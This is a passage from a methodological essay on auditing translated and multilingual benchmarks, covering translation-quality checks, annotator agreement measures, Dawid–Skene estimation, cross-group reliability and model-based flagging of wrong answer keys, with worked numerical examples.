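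The estimated share of questions with a changed meaning ranged from 5.0% in Hindi to 12.7% in Marathi. A comparison of scores in those two languages would need to allow for that difference.

Bilingual judges are good at noticing changes in meaning but less good at noticing changes in difficulty. They would probably mark the hepatitis question "Same", since *rok tap akseop* does mean hepatitis. Judges who already know the answer may also miss that the Thai name gives away the answer. It would help to also ask the judges whether someone could answer one version more easily than the other without knowing more about the subject.

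Comparing the source with a back-translation doesn't require a bilingual judge, but translating back can hide an error, as the check of *MPR-GUI* showed. The hepatitis question would also pass this comparison, because translating the Thai name back to "hepatitis" removes the clue.

Selecting items by back-translation can make a benchmark worse. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), a benchmark in Hindi and Telugu, found that the subsets selected this way were biased towards mistakes the translation system had made with high confidence. If a system consistently confuses two words in both directions, the back-translated text matches the original perfectly. A good translation that uses a natural Hindi phrase may come back worded differently and be rejected. The team instead had a fluent speaker review every sample.

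### Automatic translation scores

Programs can score far more translations than people can read. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) studied EU20, a set of five English benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. They used xCOMET-XXL, a model that compares a translation with its source and scores it from 0 to 1.

The scores varied more by benchmark than by language. Median scores were 0.97 to 0.98 for ARC and 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Across benchmarks, the typical median was 0.87 to 0.88 for German, Danish and Swedish, and 0.75 for Latvian. When three language models marked specific errors, they also marked far more in HellaSwag than in ARC, which suggests that the difference between the two benchmarks is real.

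The score tends to fall as the text gets longer. Within HellaSwag, the correlation between length and score was about −0.75 for German. Some fall is reasonable because longer texts have more chances for error, but the score may also fall with length alone. A single cut-off for all items would mostly select long ones for review, and could miss a short question in which one wrong word changes the answer.

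DeepL's unedited MMLU translations also scored higher than those in *Global MMLU*, which include human edits, in all five languages compared. The median scores were 0.96 versus 0.95 in German, and 0.93 versus 0.88 in Romanian. DeepL may have produced better translations, or its phrasing may suit the scoring model. We can't tell which from the score, and Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that such scores cannot guarantee that a translation is fully faithful or culturally appropriate.

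*IndicDBBench* provides a rare measurement of how many errors a translation score misses. It used a related score to flag suspicious translations, then mixed them with random unflagged ones so that reviewers couldn't tell which were which. In Telugu, the reviewers judged 39.1% of the flagged questions and 8.0% of the unflagged ones "Different", so the score did pick out worse translations. But the published error rate of 9.9% for the whole Telugu set implies that the score flagged only about 6% of the questions. The unflagged 94% therefore contained about 76% of the errors (0.94 × 8.0% ÷ 9.9%). In every language except Marathi, the score missed between 76% and 89% of the estimated errors.

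Automatic checks are good for finding problems that don't require judgment. In EU20, 327 of the 10,042 HellaSwag questions had empty answer options in at least one language, and a simple script can find all of them.

### Comparing equally able test-takers

The checks so far examine a question's text, but another approach is to look at how people or models answer it. A question shows differential item functioning if equally able test-takers succeed on it at different rates in different languages. Organisers of international school tests look for such questions rather than just comparing success rates, because a lower rate in one country could mean only that its pupils know less.

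A common method, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, sorts test-takers into groups with similar total scores, then compares how test-takers in each language did on the question within each group. In the next table, 100 French and 100 Thai test-takers in each group answer the hepatitis question. All the numbers are invented.

| Total score on the test | Correct in French | Correct in Thai |
|---|---|---|
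| Low | 50 | 95 |
| Middle | 70 | 98 |
| High | 90 | 99 |

The procedure combines the groups into a single odds ratio:

Σ_g (T⁺_g F⁻_g / M_g) / Σ_g (T⁻_g F⁺_g / M_g).

T⁺_g and T⁻_g are the numbers of Thai test-takers in group g who were right and wrong, F⁺_g and F⁻_g are the same for French, and M_g is the size of the group. Here M_g is always 200 and cancels out, which leaves

(95 × 50 + 98 × 30 + 99 × 10) / (5 × 50 + 2 × 70 + 1 × 90) = 8,680/480 = 18.1.

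Among people with similar total scores, the odds of a correct answer are about 18 times as high in Thai as in French. This comparison is the only check here that would readily catch the hepatitis question, and it would work even if nobody noticed the clue.

Comparing test-takers with the same total score can reveal items that are unusually easy or hard in one language compared with the rest of the test, but it can't show that the whole test is equally hard in both languages. If every Thai question were easier by the same amount, Thai test-takers would get higher totals and the procedure would match them with more able French test-takers, so no single item would stand out.

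The result also doesn't show why a difference exists. Thai pupils might do well on the question because their schools teach more about hepatitis, in which case the question correctly measures their better knowledge. And the method needs many test-takers. A few dozen models would leave only a handful in each score group, and models that share training data are not independent.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models, but tests faulty translations as a group instead of testing each item separately. Eight models answered questions from three EU20 benchmarks in English and in translation, and four other models marked translation errors. The researchers then estimated how much less often a model answered correctly when the translation contained an error, controlling for the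 language, the benchmark, the model, faults in the English question, and whether the model had answered the English question correctly.

An error went with a drop of 5.6 to 7.5 points, depending on which model had marked the errors. Among questions that the model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. Some errors had changed the question itself:

- In Danish, a science question about a shorter stopping distance became one about a shorter stopping time.
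- In Slovenian, feet became metres in a calculation, which made the expected answer wrong.
- In French, "Wrong" as a moral judgment became *Faux*, which means factually false.

Models had solved each of these in English and failed in translation. The study can't prove that errors caused the whole drop, since text that is hard to translate may also be hard to understand in the target language. But by GPT-5.2's labels, 63% of the translated answers involved a faulty translation, which would lower the overall score by about 4.3 points. When the researchers predicted scores without the errors, the models' ranking hardly changed. A developer could therefore use a translated benchmark to choose the right model but still misjudge how much worse it is in Danish than in English.

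### Annotators who read different texts

In native benchmarks, annotators in different languages may have no items in common. In *Gold vs. Translation*, annotators called 97 of 100 Danish questions culturally sensitive, but 22 of 100 Estonian ones. The questions probably account for most of the difference, but the Danish annotators may also have had a broader idea of what "sensitive" means. Fleiss' kappa can't be computed between the two groups because it needs several labels for the same item.

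In *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023) developed a measure of agreement that can be used when annotators haven't labelled the same documents. About 40 annotators had marked persuasion techniques in texts in six languages, and many had no documents in common. The measure compares the labels they gave to similar passages, even in different languages. It finds these passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for words or passages with similar meanings. They also examined how well the measure correlates with traditional agreement coefficients.

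Such a measure could match similar Danish and Estonian questions, perhaps two about how a national parliament is elected, and check whether both groups of annotators called them sensitive. Its value would depend on how many close matches exist and how well the embeddings work in both languages. Two questions can also be close in meaning but differ in a detail that matters, such as whether they name a country. The measure concerns how annotators use labels, so even perfect consistency between the two groups would not show whether a Danish question is as hard as its Estonian match.

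## Ways to check labels other than an agreement coefficient

An agreement coefficient uses only the labels that one group of annotators gave on one occasion. Other checks add outside information, such as an expert's answers, labels from a second group of annotators, or the results of many language models. These checks differ in which errors they can find and how many qualified people they need. In languages such as Lao or Yoruba, the shortage of qualified people is often the main limit.

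### Having experts solve a random sample

The most direct way to estimate how many keys are wrong is to have experts solve a random sample of items. They answer each item before seeing the key, then check sources when the two differ. The share of wrong keys in the sample estimates the share in the whole benchmark.

Suppose the experts find no errors in 300 items. If a share e of all the keys were wrong, the probability of such a clean sample would be (1 − e)^300. This falls to 5% when

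e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099,

so the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other clean samples, 3 divided by the number of items gives nearly the same limit.

| Items checked | Wrong keys found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

A team that spreads 300 checks evenly over ten languages has only 30 in each. Even if all 300 keys are right, any one language could have an error rate of 9%. The limit is tighter for a small benchmark, because the sample covers much of it. If the team checks 300 of a benchmark's 500 items and finds no errors, the whole set contains at most three, or 0.6%, with the same confidence.

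These limits assume that the experts notice every wrong key. If they notice only 80%, the limit of 1% rises to about 1.2%. A larger worry is an error that the experts share with the question-writers, because the experts may miss every instance of it.

Reviewing 300 items at ten minutes each takes 50 hours per language, and a benchmark with many subjects needs several experts. A team may not find an astronomer who reads Lao and has the time. It could pair an astronomer with a fluent Lao reader, but the astronomer would then be judging the reader's translation.

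### Hiding items with known answers

Ordinary annotators may judge thousands of items, far more than the few hundred that experts can check. A team can measure these annotators' accuracy by mixing in items whose answers it has already established, without telling them which ones. If an annotator answers 48 of 50 such items correctly, the estimated accuracy is 96%, with a 95% interval from 86% to just over 99%.

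When the annotators' job is to approve or reject answer keys, some of the hidden items should have wrong keys. Let s be the share of planted wrong keys that the annotators reject, and f the share of planted correct keys that they reject by mistake. If a share e of the real keys is wrong, they will reject a share r = se + f(1 − e) of the real items. Solving for e gives

e = (r − f)/(s − f).

Suppose annotators check 1,000 real items and reject 80% of the planted wrong keys, 2% of the planted correct keys and 5% of the real items. Kappa for the same labels would give neither these rates nor the estimates that follow from them. The estimated error rate is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 3.8%, or about 38 wrong keys. The annotators have probably caught 31 of them and missed about eight, and the other 19 rejections are mistakes.

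The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Absurd planted answers will make annotators look better than they are, so real mistakes found by an expert make better test items. The known answers must also be right in the language being tested. If a team planted the season question in Swahili with "winter" as the known answer, it would wrongly mark down annotators who answered according to the climate of Dar es Salaam.

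This method is practical for small languages because an expert needs to establish only a few dozen answers. But if the same three people do all the work in a language, they'll soon recognise the hidden items, and the team will need new ones.

### Estimating each annotator's errors without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate annotators' error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They worked with patient records, where doctors may disagree about the same patient.

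In their model, every item has a hidden true label, and π_k is the share of items whose true label is k. Each annotator r has a table of probabilities θ_r(l | k), the chance of giving label l to an item whose true label is k. The model assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent among items with the same true label. The estimation alternates between the tables and the true labels:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
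2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how common each true label is and how often each annotator gave each label to items of each kind.
3. Use these figures to calculate, for every item, the probability of each possible true label. The probability of k is proportional to π_k × Π_r θ_r(y_r | k), where y_r is the label that annotator r gave the item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each item in proportion to its probabilities, until the figures stop changing.

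In the next table, three invented annotators have judged whether 100 answer keys are valid.

| Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | valid | valid | 70 |
| faulty | valid | valid | 6 |
| valid | faulty | valid | 1 |
| valid | valid | faulty | 1 |
| faulty | faulty | valid | 7 |
| faulty | valid | faulty | 6 |
| valid | faulty | faulty | 1 |
| faulty | faulty | faulty | 8 |

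By majority vote, 78 keys are valid and 22 are faulty. If the majority is right, A rejected 21 of the 22 faulty keys, B rejected 16 and C rejected 15. Of the 78 valid keys, A rejected six, and B and C one each. Step 3 for the six keys that only A rejected compares two products:

valid: 0.78 × 6/78 × 77/78 × 77/78 = 0.0585

faulty: 0.22 × 21/22 × 6/22 × 7/22 = 0.0182

The probability that such a key is faulty is therefore 0.0182/(0.0585 + 0.0182) = 24%, although the majority called it valid. After many more rounds, this probability settles at 87%. B and C often miss faults that the other annotators catch, so if their mistakes are independent, they should sometimes both miss a fault that A has found.

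The same counts would arise if A had misread an instruction and wrongly rejected six sound keys. The model can't rule this out. It estimates seven quantities from eight counts that must add up to 100, so it can reproduce these counts exactly. Its good fit is therefore no evidence that the annotators made their mistakes independently.

### The case for such models over kappa

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Kappa describes a whole set of labels, so it can't identify which items are doubtful or which annotators are unreliable. Dawid and Skene's model estimates how probable each label is for every item, and it can use labels from an annotator who is often wrong in a predictable way. In one of the paper's examples, two of three annotators choose label 1, but the model gives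 that label a probability of only 0.11 because it is rare and the third annotator is the most accurate.

Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on 45 English words, with about 1,000 sentences for most words. Annotators chose the word's dictionary sense in each sentence. When trained students had done this earlier, their Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.50 for 20 of the words. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 online workers. For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave at least 80% of the sentences a label with a probability above 0.99. A final label cost about $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' work.

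This makes a strong case for collecting many cheap labels, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from the model. Alpha measures how consistent single students were, while the probabilities combine up to 25 labels. The probabilities are also the model's estimates, not the result of a comparison with known answers. For the verb "meet", the students often chose the sense of fulfilling a need where the workers most often chose satisfying a condition. The next version of the dictionary dropped the workers' sense, so many confident labels may have depended on a distinction that its editors gave up.

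Like kappa, the model fails when annotators make the same errors. Suppose three annotators are each right on 96% of four-option questions, and all three choose the same answer to one question. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that this answer is wrong would be about 1 in 120,000. If 5% of their unanimous answers came from a shared misconception, the chance would be 1 in 20. Passonneau and Carpenter recognise this problem. In a collection of texts that one of them helped build, annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names.

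More annotators do not necessarily help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a case in which every judge is right more often than not, but the judges tend to vote the same way on items whose true answer is "yes". If half the items are "yes" items and the judges lean towards "no" on a fifth of those, a method that assumes independence will mislabel 10% of all items, even with an unlimited number of judges. Someone who knew how the errors were linked could still find the right answers, because only "yes" items produce such lopsided votes in this case.

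Balasubramanian and colleagues also estimated the links between six language models that judged texts. Compared with a weighted majority vote, allowing for these links raised accuracy from 82% to 90% on one task, from 72% to 79% on another and from 61% to 68% on a third. Each task had between 1,000 and 3,000 items, with only two possible labels per item. Three human annotators and a few hundred items would probably provide too little data to estimate such links.

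Even the basic model can need more data than a small language has. With four answer options, it must estimate 12 probabilities for each annotator, and with only two annotators, the labels alone cannot determine them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which had two language models classify code comments, dealt with this by using 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting values. The model also ignores differences in difficulty between items, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out. When kappa is near 0.9, the model will nearly always return the majority label, since most items are unanimous.

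### Asking a second group of annotators

A second group can reveal errors that the first group shares, if the two groups have different backgrounds. Both groups label the same items, and the team compares labels across the groups instead of within them. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, call their measure of this agreement cross-kappa. For unordered labels it is

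κ_x = (P_x − Σ_j p_j q_j)/(1 − Σ_j p_j q_j),

where P_x is the share of matching labels among all pairs with one annotator from each group, and p_j and q_j are the shares of label j in the two groups.

Suppose two groups of annotators each have a kappa of 0.9 on questions with four equally common answers, but the cross-kappa is 0.6. Two annotators from the same group disagree on 7.5% of the questions, and two from different groups disagree on 30%. Each group has a consistent answer key, but the keys must differ on many questions, so at least one contains many errors or reflects a different reading of the questions.

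Wong and colleagues had people in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest label the emotions in the same videos of faces. The table shows Cohen's kappa within two of the cities and cross-kappa between them.

| Emotion | First city | Second city | Between the cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, 0.51 | Budapest, 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Awe | Mexico City, 0.12 | Budapest, 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, 0.45 | Kuala Lumpur, 0.64 | −0.03 |

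People within each city agreed moderately well about contentment, but there was no agreement between the cities. For awe, agreement within each city was so low that agreement between them could hardly be high. To allow for this, Wong and colleagues divide cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two groups' own kappas. The result is 0.69 for awe and −0.06 for contentment, so the two groups' labels for awe were fairly similar apart from the noise.

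The study also shows how much kappa can depend on the annotators. For contemplation, kappa was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, even though the groups labelled the same videos using the same form. A bootstrap over items would not have included this variation. Emotions are much more open to interpretation than exam questions, so the differences between groups of benchmark annotators should usually be smaller.

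Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted annotators label only a random subset of the items, with at least two labels per item. If the original group's kappa is much higher than the trusted group's, the original annotators may have copied from each other or followed oversimplified instructions. This comparison doesn't require known correct answers, as hidden items do, so it also suits questions of judgment.

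In a language with few speakers, it can be hard to find a second group of annotators whose background differs from the first group's. If all the available annotators studied at the same university, they may share the same misconceptions, so a high cross-kappa would be weak evidence that their answers are right. Speakers from another region or educated abroad would provide a better test.

### How reliable a majority label is

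Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between single annotators, but a benchmark often uses the majority label of three annotators, which is usually more reliable. James reports that Wong and Paritosh introduced k-rater reliability in 2022 to measure how consistent such combined labels are. With two groups of three annotators, a team can measure it directly by calculating kappa between the groups' majority labels.

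A team with only one group of annotators can estimate kappa between the majority labels of two such groups by assuming that annotators make mistakes independently. If two labels are equally common and kappa between individual annotators is 0.50, each annotator is right 85.4% of the time and the majority of three is right 94.2% of the time. Kappa between two such majorities would then be (2 × 0.942 − 1)² = 0.78. If kappa between individual annotators were 0.90, the same calculation would give 0.99.

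Kappa can therefore make a benchmark's final labels look less reliable than they are. But the estimate is too optimistic if the members of a group tend to make the same mistakes, and only a second group would reveal this.

### Asking the same annotators again

When no second group is available, a team can have the original annotators relabel some items a few weeks later, in a new order and without seeing their earlier labels. The agreement between each person's first and second labels is called intra-rater reliability.

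Comparing how well annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier labels helps to explain a low kappa. Suppose annotators have a kappa of 0.60 with each other. If each also has a kappa of only about 0.60 with their own earlier labels, slips or unclear questions could account for most of the disagreement, and more labels per item should help. If each has a kappa of 0.95 with their own earlier labels, they hold stable but different views, so the team should look at the instructions or at differences in what annotators know.

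Repeat judgments, in which the same annotators answer the same questions again, are one of the cheapest checks because they need no new people. They rely on annotators having forgotten their first answers, which is more likely for routine questions than for memorable ones. They can't detect a stable false belief, since someone in London who thinks the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer will choose summer both times.

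### Questions on which strong models contradict the key

Language models can search a whole benchmark for suspect answer keys at little cost. The simplest method is to list the questions on which several strong models agree on an answer other than the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models' statistical reasoning, checked the exam questions on which at most one model matched the key, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on a picture or on another question.

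When several models agree on an answer that contradicts the key, the key may still be right, because models often make the same mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), every usable answer was the same option and contradicted the key. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% when the researchers shuffled the answers across questions. Only a human review can settle how many of the 134 keys are right.

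*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) is similarly cautious about treating models' unanimous disagreement with an answer key as proof of an error. A manual check of three suspect questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, found independent support for an error in only one key. Another question was ambiguous, and in the third case the models had been misled by a wrong option.

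### Item statistics across many models

Comparing how strong and weak models do on each question gives more information than counting wrong answers. Models with high total scores should get a sound question right more often than models with low scores. If the answer key is wrong, this pattern may reverse, because the better models give the correct answer and are marked wrong.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses three statistics to find invalid questions. One is the correlation between models' results on a question and their total scores, and the other two measure how results on the question relate to results on the other questions. The researchers first tried them on 997 school mathematics questions, 88 of which an earlier human review had found invalid. The statistics found the invalid questions much faster than two simpler methods, one of which was Fleiss' kappa.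 The result for kappa makes sense, since agreement among models can be high whether they are all right or all wrong.

They then applied the statistics to nine benchmarks, including one in Thai, and had experts review the flagged questions. At best, 84% of the flagged questions had clear flaws. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so a sound question about Thai customs in a mostly science test could be flagged if the models that are best at science know little about Thailand.

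Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a model from educational testing. The probability that a language model with ability θ matches the key is

c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, c is the success rate of very weak models, and d is the success rate of very strong ones. They fit each item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. If the second version fits better, stronger models are more likely to contradict the key, and the item goes on the list for review.

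They applied this to almost 21,000 items from seven English benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. GPT-5.4, rather than people, judged whether the labels were right. By its judgments, 95% of the 200 most suspect items had a wrong label. Across all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 may share mistakes with the models whose answers led to the flags. A simple count of how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did almost as well, with 91.5% of its top 200 items wrong by the same standard.

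The method is less accurate with fewer models. Among the 100 most suspect items, 98% had wrong labels when all 114 models were used, 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. The results could be even worse for a language that few models handle well, because the method needs strong models as well as weak ones.

Comparisons with expert labels are scarce and often small. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested signals based on the probabilities that models assign to each answer option. It compared them with the expert labels in *MMLU-Redux* on 373 questions, only nine of which were flawed. If a method found six of the nine, its true success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. The researchers sensibly recommend using the signals only to decide which questions people should review first.

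Deleting flagged questions automatically would be a mistake. Land and Bikel warn that a hard question can look exactly like one with a wrong answer key if weak models guess and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong option. Suppose a team deletes 100 flagged questions, of which 71 are faulty and 29 are sound but hard. Two models tie on the 900 other questions, but one answers 12 of the 29 hard questions correctly and the other answers two. The first model leads by 1.1 percentage points on all 929 sound questions, but the two appear tied after the deletion.

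A qualified person should decide whether each flagged item is faulty and, where possible, repair it instead of deleting it. Reviewing some unflagged items too would show how many faults the method misses, including wrong answer keys that match strong models' answers.

### Publishing every label

Outsiders can run most of these checks if a team publishes each annotator's label for each item, with a code in place of the annotator's name. The table of counts behind Fleiss' kappa isn't enough, because Dawid and Skene's method requires a record of who gave which label. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) presents lexEN, a benchmark with one final label per item that also includes every reviewer's original choice and reasons. Others can then check the final decisions or calculate scores differently.

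Publishing the labels takes little work once they exist, but it can compromise the annotators' privacy. If only four doctors in a country could have judged medical questions in its language, replacing their names with codes will not hide who they are. The team should ask for their consent before the work starts, or publish the labels without codes that link one person's answers to each other.

When a question has no single right answer, a majority label discards information. James describes keeping the spread of labels instead. Suppose ten Thai speakers judge whether a reply is polite, and six say yes. One model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and another gives it 99%. Both match the majority label, but a score based on the squared difference from the speakers' 60%, where lower is better, would be 0 for the first model and 0.15 for the second. If several labels can be right at once, annotators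 can choose more than one, and Menzner and Leidner provide a way to measure agreement between the sets they choose.

Estimating the spread of answers requires many annotators. If two of three people say yes, the share among all speakers could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Using the spread as a label also makes sense only when people differ in judgment. If four of ten people wrongly believe that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July, the benchmark should not treat their answer as 40% correct.

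### Matching the method to the failure

The following table covers errors within one language. Checking whether an item is equally hard in two languages requires bilingual judges or a comparison of equally able test-takers from each language.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | What it needs in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts solve a random sample | Wrong keys, including those all the annotators accepted | Errors the experts share; rare errors in a small sample | Subject experts who read the language |
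| Hidden items with known answers | Careless or unqualified annotators | Trouble with faults unlike the planted ones | A few dozen items with settled answers |
| Dawid and Skene's model | Annotators who are often wrong or overuse a label | Shared errors | Three or more annotators who label the same items |
| A second group of annotators | Errors and habits peculiar to the first group | Beliefs common to both groups | At least two more annotators with a different background |
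| Repeat judgments | Slips and unstable decisions | Stable false beliefs | More time from the same annotators |
| Models' answers and item statistics | Keys that strong models contradict | Wrong keys that strong models repeat | Many models that can read the language, and a person to review the flags |
| Publishing individual labels | Problems that an overall figure hides, such as one annotator who often dissents | Errors that leave no trace in the labels | Annotators' consent and protection of their privacy |
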